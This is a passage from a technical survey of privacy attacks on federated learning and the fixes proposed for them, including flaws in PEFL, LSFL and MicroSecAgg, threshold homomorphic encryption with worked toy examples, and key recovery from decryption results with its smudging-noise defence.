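An earlier system, PEFL, had a more serious version of the same fault. Liu and colleagues published it in 2021, also as a defence against poisoning. One server collects the encrypted gradients, and a second, the cloud platform, holds the decryption key. The first server sends the cloud platform masked gradients to decrypt at three points in each round. Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, examined what the cloud platform learns at each of them:

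| Purpose | How the first server masks | What the cloud platform learns |
|---|---|---|
| Find the median of each gradient entry | Adds the same number to that entry for all participants | Exact differences between participants |
| Correlate each gradient with the medians | Multiplies all of a participant's entries by the same number | Exact ratios between the participant's entries |
| Combine the gradients | Adds the same number to all of a participant's entries | Exact differences between the participant's entries |

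The cloud platform can compute a participant's gradient from what it sees in the second and third steps. Suppose the gradient is (3, 5), the multiplier is 4 and the added number is 10. The platform sees (12, 20) in the second step and (13, 15) in the third. The two entries differ by 8 in the first pair and by 2 in the second, so the multiplier is 8/2 = 4. Dividing (12, 20) by 4 gives (3, 5). The platform can repeat this for every participant without help or deviating from the protocol.

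Schneider and colleagues also describe a simpler attack, in which the cloud platform registers as an ordinary participant and submits its own gradient. The platform can then subtract this known gradient from its masked version in the median step, which reveals the numbers that mask everyone else's gradients. They argue that PEFL's threat model permits this because the cloud platform still follows the protocol.

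The median step works only if the first server adds the same mask to every participant's value. Suppose participants A, B and C have the values 3, 5 and 8. If the server adds 20 to each, the cloud platform finds the median of 23, 25 and 28, which is 25, and subtracting 20 gives the correct answer, 5. If the server instead adds 20, 1 and 9, the cloud platform receives 23, 6 and 17. The median is then 17, and subtracting C's mask of 9 gives 8, which is wrong. The correlation step likewise needs the same multiplier for all of a participant's entries.

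Schneider and colleagues do not propose a fix for PEFL. They published their analysis in 2023 and reissued it in 2024 because later papers were still adopting PEFL's methods. They name four that repeated the errors or inherited the weakness. By September 2024, Google Scholar listed 206 citations of the PEFL paper.

### How one participant can undo LSFL

LSFL, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, has no decryption key to steal. Each participant uses a random number ε to split its update w into two shares, sending w + ε to a third-party server and w − ε to the service provider that runs the training. The average of the two shares is w, but a server with only one share cannot determine how much of it is noise.

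To find suspicious updates, the service provider halves each share it holds, subtracts the average of all updates and sends the result to the third party. Like the previous aggregate in ShieldFL, this average hides the individual values but is identical for all participants. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the third party can remove the average with the help of one participant.

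Suppose B's update is 5, split into 1 for the third party and 9 for the service provider, and C's update is 8, split into 14 and 2. For B, the third party receives 9/2 minus the average, and for C, it receives 2/2 minus the average. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the average and leaves 3.5, half the difference between the service provider's two shares. If C reveals that its share was 2, B's must be 2 + 2·3.5 = 9. The third party already has B's other share, 1, so it can calculate B's update as (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The same calculation works for every other participant.

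LSFL's security analysis assumed that the servers would not collude with each other and that most participants would be honest. Neither assumption rules out a single dishonest participant who helps a server. *FheFL* (2023) had already criticised LSFL for relying on participants not to collude with a server. It also pointed out that a server could mount a Sybil attack by registering fake participants under its own control. The server would then not need to recruit a real participant.

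Herath and colleagues propose a replacement in which the third party assigns participants to overlapping groups and sends the service provider only the total of its shares for each group, so the servers no longer exchange a value for each participant. The service provider measures how far each group's average lies from the overall average, then scores each participant by adding the distances for its groups. A participant who sends false updates pushes all of its groups away from the overall average, so it receives a high score.

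With ten participants, the system uses seven groups, one of which contains everybody. Herath and colleagues argue that seven group totals are too few to determine ten unknown updates, as long as the two servers do not collude. The attack on LSFL is harder to repeat here because the individual values it relied on are no longer available. But counting equations gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of security against colluding participants, because each one that reveals its own values reduces the number of unknowns.

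### Is MicroSecAgg's permanent mask a weakness?

MicroSecAgg, which Y. Guo and colleagues presented in 2024, uses masks to protect gradients from the server. In earlier protocols, participants agree on new masks every round, which takes many messages. In MicroSecAgg, each participant instead chooses one secret random number before training and uses it as its mask in every round. It also gives the other participants shares of this number, so that they can help the server remove the sum of all masks even if some participants have gone offline.

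*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) argues that an eavesdropper can exploit the permanent mask without any participant colluding. If a participant's mask is 40 and its gradients in two successive rounds are 5 and 9, the masked values are 45 and 49. Subtracting them gives 4, the change in the gradient. The eavesdropper learns neither the mask nor the gradients, but the paper cites earlier attacks that extract information about training data from such differences.

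However, the eavesdropper does not see 45 and 49 directly. In round k, a participant with the masked value X sends H(k)^X, where H(k) is a public number that changes every round and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Recovering X requires computing a discrete logarithm. This is feasible if X is small, and the server relies on that to read the aggregate after removing the masks. While the mask is in place, X is a large random number, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover it with a conventional computer.

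Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough computing power for this step, and they report no experiment. But anyone who could compute such logarithms could break the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard hardness assumption that protocols of this type rely on. At least for the basic version of MicroSecAgg, the attack therefore describes what would happen if the outer layer of protection failed. It is much weaker evidence than the attacks on ShieldFL and PEFL, which need only elementary arithmetic.

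The proposed fix keeps the permanent secret but no longer uses it as the mask. Each participant feeds the secret and the round number into a pseudorandom function to produce a new, unpredictable mask for that round. Subtracting one round's message from another's would then no longer cancel the masks. Flamingo and e-SeaFL, two other secure aggregation protocols, already derive their masks this way.

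The server must still be able to remove the sum of the new masks. Zhang and colleagues suggest a key-homomorphic pseudorandom function, which turns the sum of the participants' secrets into the sum of their masks. Participants could also prepare separate masks for all rounds in advance, but for a model with a million weights trained for 100 rounds, each participant would need 100 million masks and the shares of each.

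### Functional encryption and its misuse

In functional encryption, a decryption key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on a message, rather than the whole message as an ordinary secret key would. In the multi-input version, the calculation can combine messages from several people, so a server could hold a key that reveals only the sum of all gradients. Even if the server shared this key with a participant, neither could use it to decrypt a single gradient directly.

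The key for the sum must also be restricted to ciphertexts from the same round. In general, multi-input functional encryption lets a key holder combine any ciphertexts, including ones from different rounds. Suppose A and B send 3 and 5 in one round and 4 and 7 in the next. The server should learn only the totals, 8 and 11. If nothing ties a ciphertext to its round, the server can also add A's first gradient to B's second and get 10. Comparing this with the first total reveals that B's gradient rose by 2. The server can do this without a colluder, and it learns the same kind of information that the attack on MicroSecAgg is meant to reveal.

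Multi-client functional encryption prevents such mixing by labeling each ciphertext, for example with the round number, and combining only ciphertexts with the same label. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption, Revisited* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that all existing federated learning schemes based on functional encryption used the multi-input version, and that its misuse caused several security problems.

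Their remedy is a new scheme, dual-mode decentralised multi-client functional encryption. Decentralising the scheme addresses another weakness of the basic design, in which an authority holds a master key and can issue a key for any calculation, including one that returns a single participant's gradient. In decentralised schemes, participants create their own secret keys and issue functional keys jointly, so there is no master key to steal or misuse.

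Chang and colleagues also set up a fresh instance of the scheme for each subset of participants. Separate instances use unrelated keys, so their ciphertexts cannot be combined. The researchers prove the framework secure against semi-honest parties and report accuracy and training speed comparable to the basic scheme based on functional encryption. Creating these instances requires more setup, particularly if the set of participants changes often.

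### How the attacks compare

The four attacks on named systems differ most in how much help the attacker needs and how much it gains:

| System | What repeats | Attacker | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldFL | One mask on both gradients in a comparison | Second server alone | Differences between gradients; all gradients once one is known |
| PEFL | Masks across participants and across gradient entries | Cloud platform alone | All gradients |
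| LSFL | The average subtracted from every share | Third-party server and one participant | All updates |
| MicroSecAgg | Each participant's mask in every round | Eavesdropper able to compute the discrete logarithms | Changes in a participant's gradient between rounds |

In each case, the same unknown number protects two or more values, and the attacker removes it by comparing them. Wu and colleagues trace the leaks in two-server systems to the practice of comparing every gradient with the same baseline, which makes it easy to design an insecure protocol. That explanation fits ShieldFL and LSFL well, but not MicroSecAgg, which has no baseline and whose designers reused the mask to send fewer messages.

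The difficulty of the repair also depends on why the secret was reused. MicroSecAgg can change its masks every round with some extra overhead. PEFL cannot do the same in its median step because the calculation depends on the common mask. A secure version would need a different way to find the median.

Giving every participant a different key would not have prevented these leaks. ShieldFL's participants already hold different key shares, and the second server reads the differences after a decryption that the protocol requires. Per-participant keys can stop a server and one participant from decrypting a gradient on their own, but the decryptions that the protocol requires must also not reveal the gradients.

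## How does splitting the decryption key among participants stop the attack?

If all participants share one decryption key, a server that colludes with any one of them can decrypt every participant's updates. Threshold encryption prevents this by splitting the secret key into shares and giving each participant only one. Participants still encrypt under the same public key, but decryption requires them to cooperate, so the server can't decrypt anything with a single participant's share.

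Cryptographers call a scheme multiparty homomorphic encryption when it splits the decryption key among participants and can also compute on ciphertexts. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential version. They designed it for BFV and also implemented it for CKKS, in the open-source library Lattigo.

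### One public key from many secrets

Nobody generates a complete key and cuts it into pieces. Each participant i draws its own small random secret, s_i, and the secret key is the sum of these secrets over all L participants:

s = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_L.

No participant ever calculates this sum. They do need a public key that matches it, and they build one without revealing their shares. They first agree on a public random polynomial p1, for instance by feeding the same public seed into a pseudorandom function. Each participant then publishes

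p0,i = −p1·s_i + e_i,

where e_i is a small random error. Because of this error, anyone who wants to work out s_i from p0,i has to solve the ring learning with errors problem. Adding up all the contributions gives

p0 = −p1·(s_1 + … + s_L) + (e_1 + … + e_L) = −p1·s + e,

where e is the sum of the errors. The pair (p0, p1) is the collective public key. It has the same form as the key that a single owner of s would publish. The secrets combine in this way only because everyone used the same p1.

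In the miniature scheme, the secret key 7 now exists only as the shares 2, 4 and 1. Suppose the participants agree on p1 = 321:

| Participant | Share s_i | Error e_i | −321·s_i + e_i | Published value, modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −641 | 359 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −1285 | 715 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −320 | 680 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | −2246 | 754 |

The collective public key is (754, 321). Participants can encrypt with it without their shares or one another's help. We can reuse the ciphertexts from the first example, since decryption works the same way whether a participant encrypted with the secret key or the public key. The server adds the ciphertexts as before and gets (585, 368).

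The key and its error are now sums of L terms, so ciphertexts contain more noise than they would with a single key owner. Mouchet and colleagues found that the key's error grows only in proportion to the number of participants, and they do not consider this growth a problem even for large groups.

### Decrypting only the total

The owner of a complete key would decrypt a ciphertext (c0, c1) by computing c0 + c1·s. Since s is a sum, c1·s is the sum of the terms c1·s_i, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that each participant can calculate its own term. The server therefore sends the participants the encrypted total, and each returns a partial decryption:

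h_i = s_i·c1 + n_i.

Here n_i is smudging noise, which keeps the partial decryption from revealing the share. Whoever collects all the partial decryptions adds them to c0 and gets the scaled message plus some noise. Dividing by the scale factor and rounding then gives the aggregate.

Before noise, the partial decryptions of (585, 368) are:

- A: 2·368 = 736
- B: 4·368 = 1472, which is 472 modulo 1000
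- C: 1·368 = 368

They add up to 1576, which is 576 modulo 1000. Adding c0 gives 585 + 576 = 1161, or 161 modulo 1000. Dividing by 10 gives 16.1, which rounds to 16, the sum of 3, 5 and 8. The participants have applied the key 7 without anyone learning it.

Anyone who sees all the partial decryptions can read the total. If only one party should learn it, participants can instead jointly convert the encrypted total into a ciphertext under that party's public key. Mouchet and colleagues designed this step so that all its messages can be public.

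In *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024) timed a round with 16 participants and a model of about 1.6 million parameters on a laptop processor. Creating the collective key took each participant 4.4 milliseconds, encryption 1.1 seconds and joint decryption 2.5 seconds. The server added the ciphertexts in about a quarter of a second. With 32 participants and higher numerical precision, the total computing time rose from 3.9 to 8.7 seconds with the BFV scheme. These totals exclude the time spent sending messages.

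### What can a colluding participant still do?

Suppose A gives the server its share, and they try to read B's ciphertext, (857, 456). They can compute only

857 + 456·2 = 1769,

which is 769 modulo 1000 and decodes to 77 instead of 5. If C joins them, they hold 2 + 1 = 3 of the 7 and get 225, which is also wrong. They need 49, and only B's share can supply the difference.

B's gradient is therefore safe as long as B protects its own share and does not help decrypt that ciphertext. With a shared key, B had to rely on every other participant to keep the key secret. An intruder who steals another hospital's share cannot decrypt B's gradient with it either.

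The participants no longer need private channels to the server, because nobody acting alone can decrypt an intercepted ciphertext. They do need authenticated channels, which let recipients verify who sent a message.

### What exactly does the scheme guarantee?

According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the scheme meets the privacy goal from the first section, so even if the server colludes with all but one participant, the colluders learn only the aggregate and what they can infer by combining it with their own gradients. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the colluding participants in advance and that all colluders follow the protocol. It also requires that ring learning with errors is hard and that participants add enough smudging noise.

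B's partial decryption of the total may look like a risk, since B computes it with its secret share. But colluders who know the total can already predict it almost exactly. A and C know that the total is 16, so the decryption should come to about 160. Subtracting c0 and their own partial decryptions gives

160 − 585 − 736 − 368 = −1529,

or 471 modulo 1000. B's actual value before noise is 472. The difference of 1 is the noise in the added ciphertexts, and the smudging noise has to hide it because attackers can use such differences to recover keys.

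If only one participant is honest, the colluders can still recover that participant's gradient by subtraction. Protecting individual gradients therefore requires at least two honest participants, although the mathematical statement also covers the case with one.

### Why must participants refuse to decrypt anything else?

Threshold encryption determines how many shareholders must take part in a decryption, but not which ciphertext they decrypt. A dishonest server can therefore read one participant's gradient even if every participant is honest. Suppose the server sends out B's ciphertext, (857, 456), and claims that it is the encrypted total. If all three participants respond, their partial decryptions before noise are 912, 824 and 456, which add up to 192 modulo 1000. The server then computes 857 + 192 = 1049, or 49 modulo 1000, which decodes to B's gradient, 5.

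An honest participant must therefore help decrypt only genuine aggregates, but it cannot recognise one by inspection because every ciphertext looks random. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues exclude this problem from their security analysis by assuming that the server adds the ciphertexts as instructed. Under their definition, the attacker can see decryptions only of properly made ciphertexts and of the results of permitted calculations on them.

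Participants who do not trust the server that far need evidence. Mouchet and colleagues mention the option of publishing all the protocol's messages. In federated learning, each participant could then add up the ciphertexts itself and check the result before responding. This is safe with key shares, whereas a shared key would let every participant decrypt the published ciphertexts. However, each participant has to download everyone's ciphertexts, which cancels much of the benefit of having a server add them up.

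Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, could replace the download. Mouchet and colleagues consider them practical for the participants' own steps but expect proofs of the server's calculation to be considerably harder in general.

### All the shares or only some?

In the scheme described so far, decryption needs every share, so one absent participant can block a training round. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2022) relaxes this requirement so that any t of the n participants can decrypt. The method adds one round of messages to the setup and needs no trusted party to distribute the shares.

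It uses Shamir secret sharing, which hides a secret in a polynomial. For t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Suppose the three participants choose these lines:

- A, with the secret 2, chooses 2 + 3x.
- B, with the secret 4, chooses 4 + x.
- C, with the secret 1, chooses 1 + 5x.

Each participant privately sends A the value of its line at x = 1, B the value at x = 2 and C the value at x = 3. A adds up the values for x = 1 and gets 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. B gets 8 + 6 + 11 = 25, and C gets 11 + 7 + 16 = 34. These new shares lie on the line 7 + 9x, which is the sum of the three original lines. The secret key is this line's value at x = 0, which is 7. Because it takes two points to determine a line, any two participants can combine their new shares to find the key, but one new share is not enough.

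If C is offline, A and B can still decrypt the total. Modulo 1000, their partial decryptions before noise is added are 16·368 = 5888, or 888, and 25·368 = 9200, or 200. A line's value at 0 is twice its value at 1 minus its value at 2, so the result is 2·888 − 200 = 1576, or 576, the same number that all three participants produced before.

For a general t, participants use polynomials of degree t − 1, which t points determine. The numbers that take the place of 2 and −1 are called Lagrange coefficients, and they depend on which participants take part. A and C would need 3/2 and −1/2, but halving does not always work modulo 1000. Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux choose the points in their scheme to avoid this problem.

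The threshold also tells an attacker how many participants to recruit. A and B can combine their new shares into the complete key, 2·16 − 25 = 7. With the server's help, they can then decrypt C's ciphertext, (558, 789): 558 + 789·7 = 6081, or 81, which decodes to 8. A scheme with threshold t therefore tolerates at most t − 1 colluding participants. In a federation of ten, the options include:

| Shares needed to decrypt | Colluders tolerated | Participants who may be absent |
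|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 is equivalent to a shared key. Each increase in the threshold allows for one more colluder and one fewer absence.

The threshold also has to grow with the number of participants. Suppose again that each participant has an independent 1% chance of leaking its secret. With 100 participants, the chance of at least one leak, which would expose a shared key, is about 63%. The chance of at least five leaks is only about 0.3%, so a threshold of five is much safer. But with 1,000 participants, the chance of at least five leaks is about 97%, so the same threshold offers almost no protection.

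A system's threshold does not show how much collusion its designers considered. Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026) describe a t-of-n system in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*. The participants hold the key shares and exchange partial decryptions with one another, while the server only adds ciphertexts. Yet the security model assumes that participants do not collude. The secret sharing should still withstand t − 1 colluders, but the system's stated guarantee does not cover collusion.

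Largillier and colleagues also create new keys every round. Otherwise, an attacker could collect partial decryptions from different groups of participants and use them to recover key shares.

### When servers hold the shares

Some recent designs split the key among servers instead of participants. In the prototype of *PoCoFL* (2026), three servers each hold a share, and decryption needs all three. The servers attach proofs that their partial decryptions are correct, which partly addresses the problem of a dishonest server. However, a trusted dealer generates the shares, so participants must also trust the dealer not to keep or leak the key.

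In *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), two or more servers draw their own secrets and build a collective public key in the way described above, so no dealer is needed. The paper calls the encryption multi-key, but it is threshold encryption in the sense used here, with one public key and a secret key that exists only as shares. Decryption requires every server. Kasyap and colleagues have the servers decrypt because they consider joint decryption by a large number of participants infeasible. Their experiments used up to ten servers and 200 participants.

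Participants in PRoVeFL hold no key shares, so colluding with one does not help a server decrypt. But participants also cannot protect their gradients by withholding a share. They depend on at least one server being honest, much as in the two-server systems described earlier, though an attacker may have to corrupt more servers.

PRoVeFL's main addition is a defence against poisoning that works with several published methods for filtering out false gradients. These methods compare individual gradients, so the servers have to decrypt more than the aggregate. The servers first create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows. Each participant multiplies its gradient u by r in encrypted form, and the servers calculate differences or distances between the results. They then jointly decrypt values such as r·(u_i − u_j). The factor r hides the size of the difference but not its sign,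 so the servers can still sort the gradients and discard the extremes.

The servers also check one another's work. Each participant publishes a commitment to every entry of its gradient, a number that fixes the entry's value without showing it directly. If a server reports a false difference, that difference will not match the commitments. An honest server then refuses to release its share of the results, and the round stops.

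In experiments on small colour images, accuracy was around 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of the participants were malicious. The amount of communication depends heavily on the filtering method. With 200 participants, two servers and 100,000 parameters, comparing every gradient with one trusted reference needed about 0.5 GB, while comparing all pairs of gradients needed 26 GB.

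Kasyap and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who knows u and colludes with a server that sees r·u could find r by division. This would help the attackers because the same r masks everyone's gradients. To prevent this, Kasyap and colleagues add another random number to each masked value, small enough not to change the order. They argue that this protects against any coalition of participants and servers, but their confidentiality proofs cover only an attacker who controls a single server, and the proofs leave out the added number. The leaks in ShieldFL and PEFL also came from masked comparisons, so the masked comparison is the part of PRoVeFL that most needs a fuller proof. PRoVeFL's published formula for partial decryption also has no noise term, which an implementation would have to add to protect the servers' key shares.

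## Can a key be worked out from decrypted results?

A server that has both an encrypted total and its decryption can sometimes calculate the secret key, even if no participant gives it a key or key share. A participant in a threshold system can sometimes do the same. Researchers have recovered keys this way from several widely used encryption libraries, and in 2025 they showed that federated learning is also vulnerable. The main defence is the smudging noise that participants add to their partial decryptions, but this noise has to be very large, which makes the ciphertexts larger.

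### What the standard proofs leave out

Most security proofs for homomorphic encryption use the chosen-plaintext game described earlier, known as IND-CPA. The attacker can encrypt any message but never sees a decryption. This is a fair description of a server that only adds ciphertexts. It does not fit a server that also receives the aggregate, or one that helps to train a model whose weights later become public. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, give the second case as an example. (FHE stands for fully homomorphic encryption, which can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them.)

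Working out the key from decrypted results is a greater concern with threshold encryption, because every participant sees both the encrypted total and its decryption but must not learn the complete key. Participants who share one key also see decrypted results, but they already have the key.

In 2021, Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition of security, IND-CPA-D, in which the D stands for decryption. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the other side encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. The attacker may then request calculations on the ciphertexts and see the decrypted results, but only if both sets of messages should give the same answer. The scheme is secure if the attacker still cannot tell which set was encrypted.

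An attacker who chose the messages can work out the right answers without decryption, so they learn nothing new if decryption always returns exactly those answers. If it returns a slightly different number, the difference can contain information about the key.

The definition still describes a passive attacker, so it does not cover forged ciphertexts.

### How an approximate result exposes the key

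CKKS, the scheme for decimal numbers, leaves the ciphertext's noise in the decrypted result. Suppose that in a later round of the miniature scheme, the encrypted total is (538, 369). Decrypting it with the key 7 gives 538 + 369·7 = 3121, which is 121 modulo 1000. A scheme like CKKS divides this by 10 and returns 12.1.

A server that receives this result can multiply it by 10 again and write

538 + 369·s = 121 (modulo 1000).

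The only solution is s = 7. The server did not need to know that the true total was 12 to find it. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning models, likewise states that the attack by Li and Micciancio does not require the message.

BFV would have rounded the result to 12. The left side of the equation could then be any number from 115 to 124, which leaves ten possible keys. Real ciphertexts have thousands of coefficients, each with its own noise, so an attacker could not try every combination. But an attacker who learns the noise in enough ciphertexts can find the key by solving linear equations.

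The developers of PALISADE, an encryption library, told users about the finding and explained that IND-CPA might be too weak for some applications of approximate schemes. Other libraries added warnings or countermeasures. Most cryptographers concluded that exact schemes such as BFV were safe.

### Why exact schemes are also at risk

In 2024, two teams showed that this conclusion was wrong. Li and Micciancio had proved exact schemes safe on the assumption that decryption practically never fails. Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, point out that most competitive implementations do not meet this condition. To keep ciphertexts small, the designers of these implementations estimate the noise under typical conditions and accept a small chance that decryption fails. The default settings of the TFHE-rs library allow about one failure in 2⁴⁰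 operations, and a related tool allows about one in 2¹⁷, or 131,000.

A decryption error reveals something about the noise. In the miniature scheme, noise of 6 turns an encrypted 16 into 166, which rounds to 17. Anyone who knows the answer should be 16 learns that the noise was too large to round away. Attackers can combine many such observations to work out the noise and then the key.

The usual estimates also assume that the noise in different ciphertexts is independent, so much of it cancels when they are added. The typical noise in a sum of 100 independent ciphertexts is ten times that of a single one. If all 100 are copies of the same ciphertext, nothing cancels and the noise is 100 times as large. An attacker who can choose the calculation can therefore cause errors that would be practically impossible under the usual estimates.

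Checri and colleagues tested five libraries on a laptop. The table shows one set of parameters for each:

| Library | Scheme | Time to recover the key | Decryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | BFV | 1 min 20 s | 664,138 |
| Lattigo | BFV | 1 min 25 s | 326,947 |
| OpenFHE | BFV | 75 min 30 s | 6,630,736 |
| TFHElib | TFHE | 0.4 s | 223,098 |
| HElib | BGV | Not recovered | – |

The attack failed against HElib because the library tracks the noise and won't decrypt a ciphertext once the noise might cause an error. Checri and colleagues propose a stricter version of this check as a countermeasure for single-key systems, where it has less overhead than adding smudging noise.

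Low error rates can also make an attack very slow. Cheon and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 300 years on a single processor thread to perform the 2⁴⁰ operations that produce one error in TFHE-rs. They simulated the errors instead and recovered the key from 256 of them.

### From the security game to federated learning

These experiments gave the attacker more freedom than a normal training run would, because the attacker chose the messages and calculations and requested hundreds of thousands of decryptions. In federated learning, the server is supposed to only add the participants' ciphertexts. A model with 1.6 million parameters fills about 100 ciphertexts if each holds 16,384 numbers, so the participants would decrypt about 100,000 ciphertexts in 1,000 rounds.

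In *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used the attacks on exact schemes to recover keys in federated learning. They describe substantial threats from the server and from a single participant. Both kinds of attack are stealthy and barely affect training progress or the final model's quality, so participants could not rely on poor results to detect them.

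Recovering the complete key is more serious than obtaining one key share, because a server that does so can read every gradient without colluding with anyone. A participant who does so can read any ciphertext they obtain, including all of them if the federation uses public channels.

### How much smudging noise is enough?

Anyone who combines the partial decryptions learns only the sum of the ciphertext noise and the smudging noise. The less the ciphertext noise changes the distribution of this sum, the less an attacker can learn from the sum.

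Checri and colleagues recommend a variance of

σ²_smudging = 2^λ · σ²_ciphertext,

where λ is the desired security level, commonly 128. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise. The smudging noise is therefore typically 2⁶⁴ times as large as the ciphertext noise, or about 18 billion billion times.

The factor is so large because averaging repeated decryptions reduces random noise. If the smudging noise is k times as large as the ciphertext noise, an attacker needs roughly k² decryptions to detect the ciphertext noise. With k = 2⁶⁴, this is about 2¹²⁸ decryptions, which is as infeasible as trying every 128-bit key.

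Much smaller amounts do not work. Checri and colleagues examined Lattigo's threshold version of BFV:

| Standard deviation of each participant's smudging noise | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, an option up to version 4 | The attack works unchanged |
| 3.2, the default in version 5 | Key recovered in 18 min 20 s with five participants |
| 2³⁰, a value in the library's examples | A slower attack remains practical, with about 50 times as many ciphertexts |
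| 2⁶⁴ times the ciphertext noise | The attack fails |

For the third row, they confirmed the decisive step in an experiment but did not report a complete key recovery. The noise in a ciphertext grows with every calculation, and the smudging noise has to grow with it. The value of 2³⁰ looks large, but it is fixed.

Recent systems still use less noise. HE-OFT adds smudging noise only eight times as large as the noise of a fresh ciphertext, a value from the library's tests. The paper acknowledges that the underlying scheme's security argument requires the smudging noise to dominate the ciphertext's noise, and that repeated queries can average out noise this small.

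### When large noise still reveals the key

Even very large noise can fail if it has a recognisable pattern. In the t-of-n example from the previous section, A and B decrypted the total by doubling A's partial decryption and subtracting B's. This also doubles any smudging noise A has already added. If B colludes with the server and removes its own noise from the result, the ciphertext noise plus twice A's noise remains. Twice a whole number is always even, so the colluders can tell whether the ciphertext noise is odd or even, however much noise A added.

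In *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, Cho, Kim and Lee found a more damaging version of this problem in a scheme that Boneh and colleagues published in 2018. In larger groups, the multipliers can be so large that the remainder reveals the exact ciphertext noise. A coalition of t − 1 participants, one fewer than decryption requires, can then recover the secret key. The scheme had a security proof, but one step omitted a multiplier from the ciphertext noise.

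The attack depends on the number of participants N, the threshold t and the largest possible ciphertext noise B. Cho and colleagues estimate that it succeeds at least half the time under either of two conditions:

- B is at most N^(0.7·t/log t), and the colluders see partial decryptions from one honest participant.
- √(t + 1)·B is at most N^(0.4·t), t is at most half of N, and the colluders see partial decryptions from several honest participants.

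These limits come from simulations rather than a proof. For 100 participants and a threshold of 50, the average limit for the first attack was roughly 10²¹.

To avoid fractions, the scheme by Boneh and colleagues multiplies its noise by (N!)², where N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. Cho and colleagues repair the proof by increasing the factor on the ciphertext noise to (N!)⁴, which makes that noise divisible by the multipliers too, so the remainder reveals nothing.

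They argue that the repaired scheme would still be insecure with current libraries, which add ciphertexts without refreshing the noise. An attacker who can choose the calculation can therefore cancel the new factor. Refreshing the noise after every addition would prevent this but slow the system down considerably. This second attack is less relevant to a federation that decrypts only sums, because no one has that much control over the calculation. The first attack needs only ordinary decryption results.

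Both attacks rely on how this scheme combines noise and multipliers, so they do not break every threshold scheme that uses Shamir sharing. But Checri and colleagues warn that any participant in a t-of-n decryption can attack the key if the others add too little smudging noise.

### What the noise costs

Smudging noise of the recommended size makes every ciphertext longer. The scale factor that separates the message from the noise has to grow by a factor of about 2⁶⁴, and so does the modulus. Each coefficient then needs about 64 more bits, so a ciphertext with 60-bit coefficients would roughly double in size. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that at λ = 128 the noise can easily double the amount of data sent. The noise also complicates the software, because the random numbers no longer fit into the 64-bit units that processors normally handle. The same researchers have since designed a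 protocol without a common public key, which avoids most of this noise.

Checri and colleagues measured the effect on computing time for BFV with five participants. Multiplying two ciphertexts took between 1.1 and 4.3 times as long, depending on how many successive multiplications the parameters had to support. Federated averaging needs no such multiplications, so for most federations the additional data matters more than the slower multiplication.

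### Could a narrower definition permit less noise?

IND-CPA-D lets an attacker choose any calculation that the scheme supports, while a federation needs only the sum of its participants' gradients. In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues argue that this generality leads to impractically large parameters. They propose specifying the permitted calculations and input range before generating the keys. The scheme then needs only enough noise to protect those calculations, but the security guarantee covers no others.

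Under this definition, several published attacks misuse a library rather than expose weaknesses in it. For example, Guo and others (a different Guo from the one cited earlier) presented an attack on OpenFHE's version of CKKS in 2024. They let the library estimate the noise for a sum of independent ciphertexts, then added copies of a single ciphertext. Alexandru and colleagues regard these as two different calculations that need separate estimates. They also object that Cheon and colleagues' attack on BFV bypassed OpenFHE's normal method of choosing parameters. Cheon and colleagues describe the same experiment as breaking the library's default implementation.

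Alexandru and colleagues prove that an exact scheme secure under IND-CPA is also secure under their version of IND-CPA-D, provided that decryption errors are negligibly rare for the permitted calculations. For CKKS, they give a formula for the added noise with a separate parameter s for the protection that the noise provides:

σ = √12 · 2^(s/2) · (estimated error).

They consider s = 60 acceptable for some applications with few decryptions, which gives noise roughly 2³² times the estimated error. However, they warn that using the same key for a billion calculations at this setting could lead to a total break. A federation that chooses a smaller s therefore has to limit how often it decrypts before replacing its keys.

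It must also ensure that the server performs only the permitted calculation, and Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge that a library cannot prevent every misuse. Their definition suits hospitals that trust the server to add correctly. Participants without that trust would need one of the checks described in the previous section, and smaller noise would leave them less protected if the check failed.

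Another way to add less noise has proved unsafe. Some software estimates the noise in each ciphertext at decryption and adds only as much as that ciphertext seems to need. In *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) recovered the full key from a version of CKKS in OpenFHE that works this way, within hours on an average laptop. Alexandru and colleagues had earlier thought that this method might leak information about the key, but only a small amount in practice.

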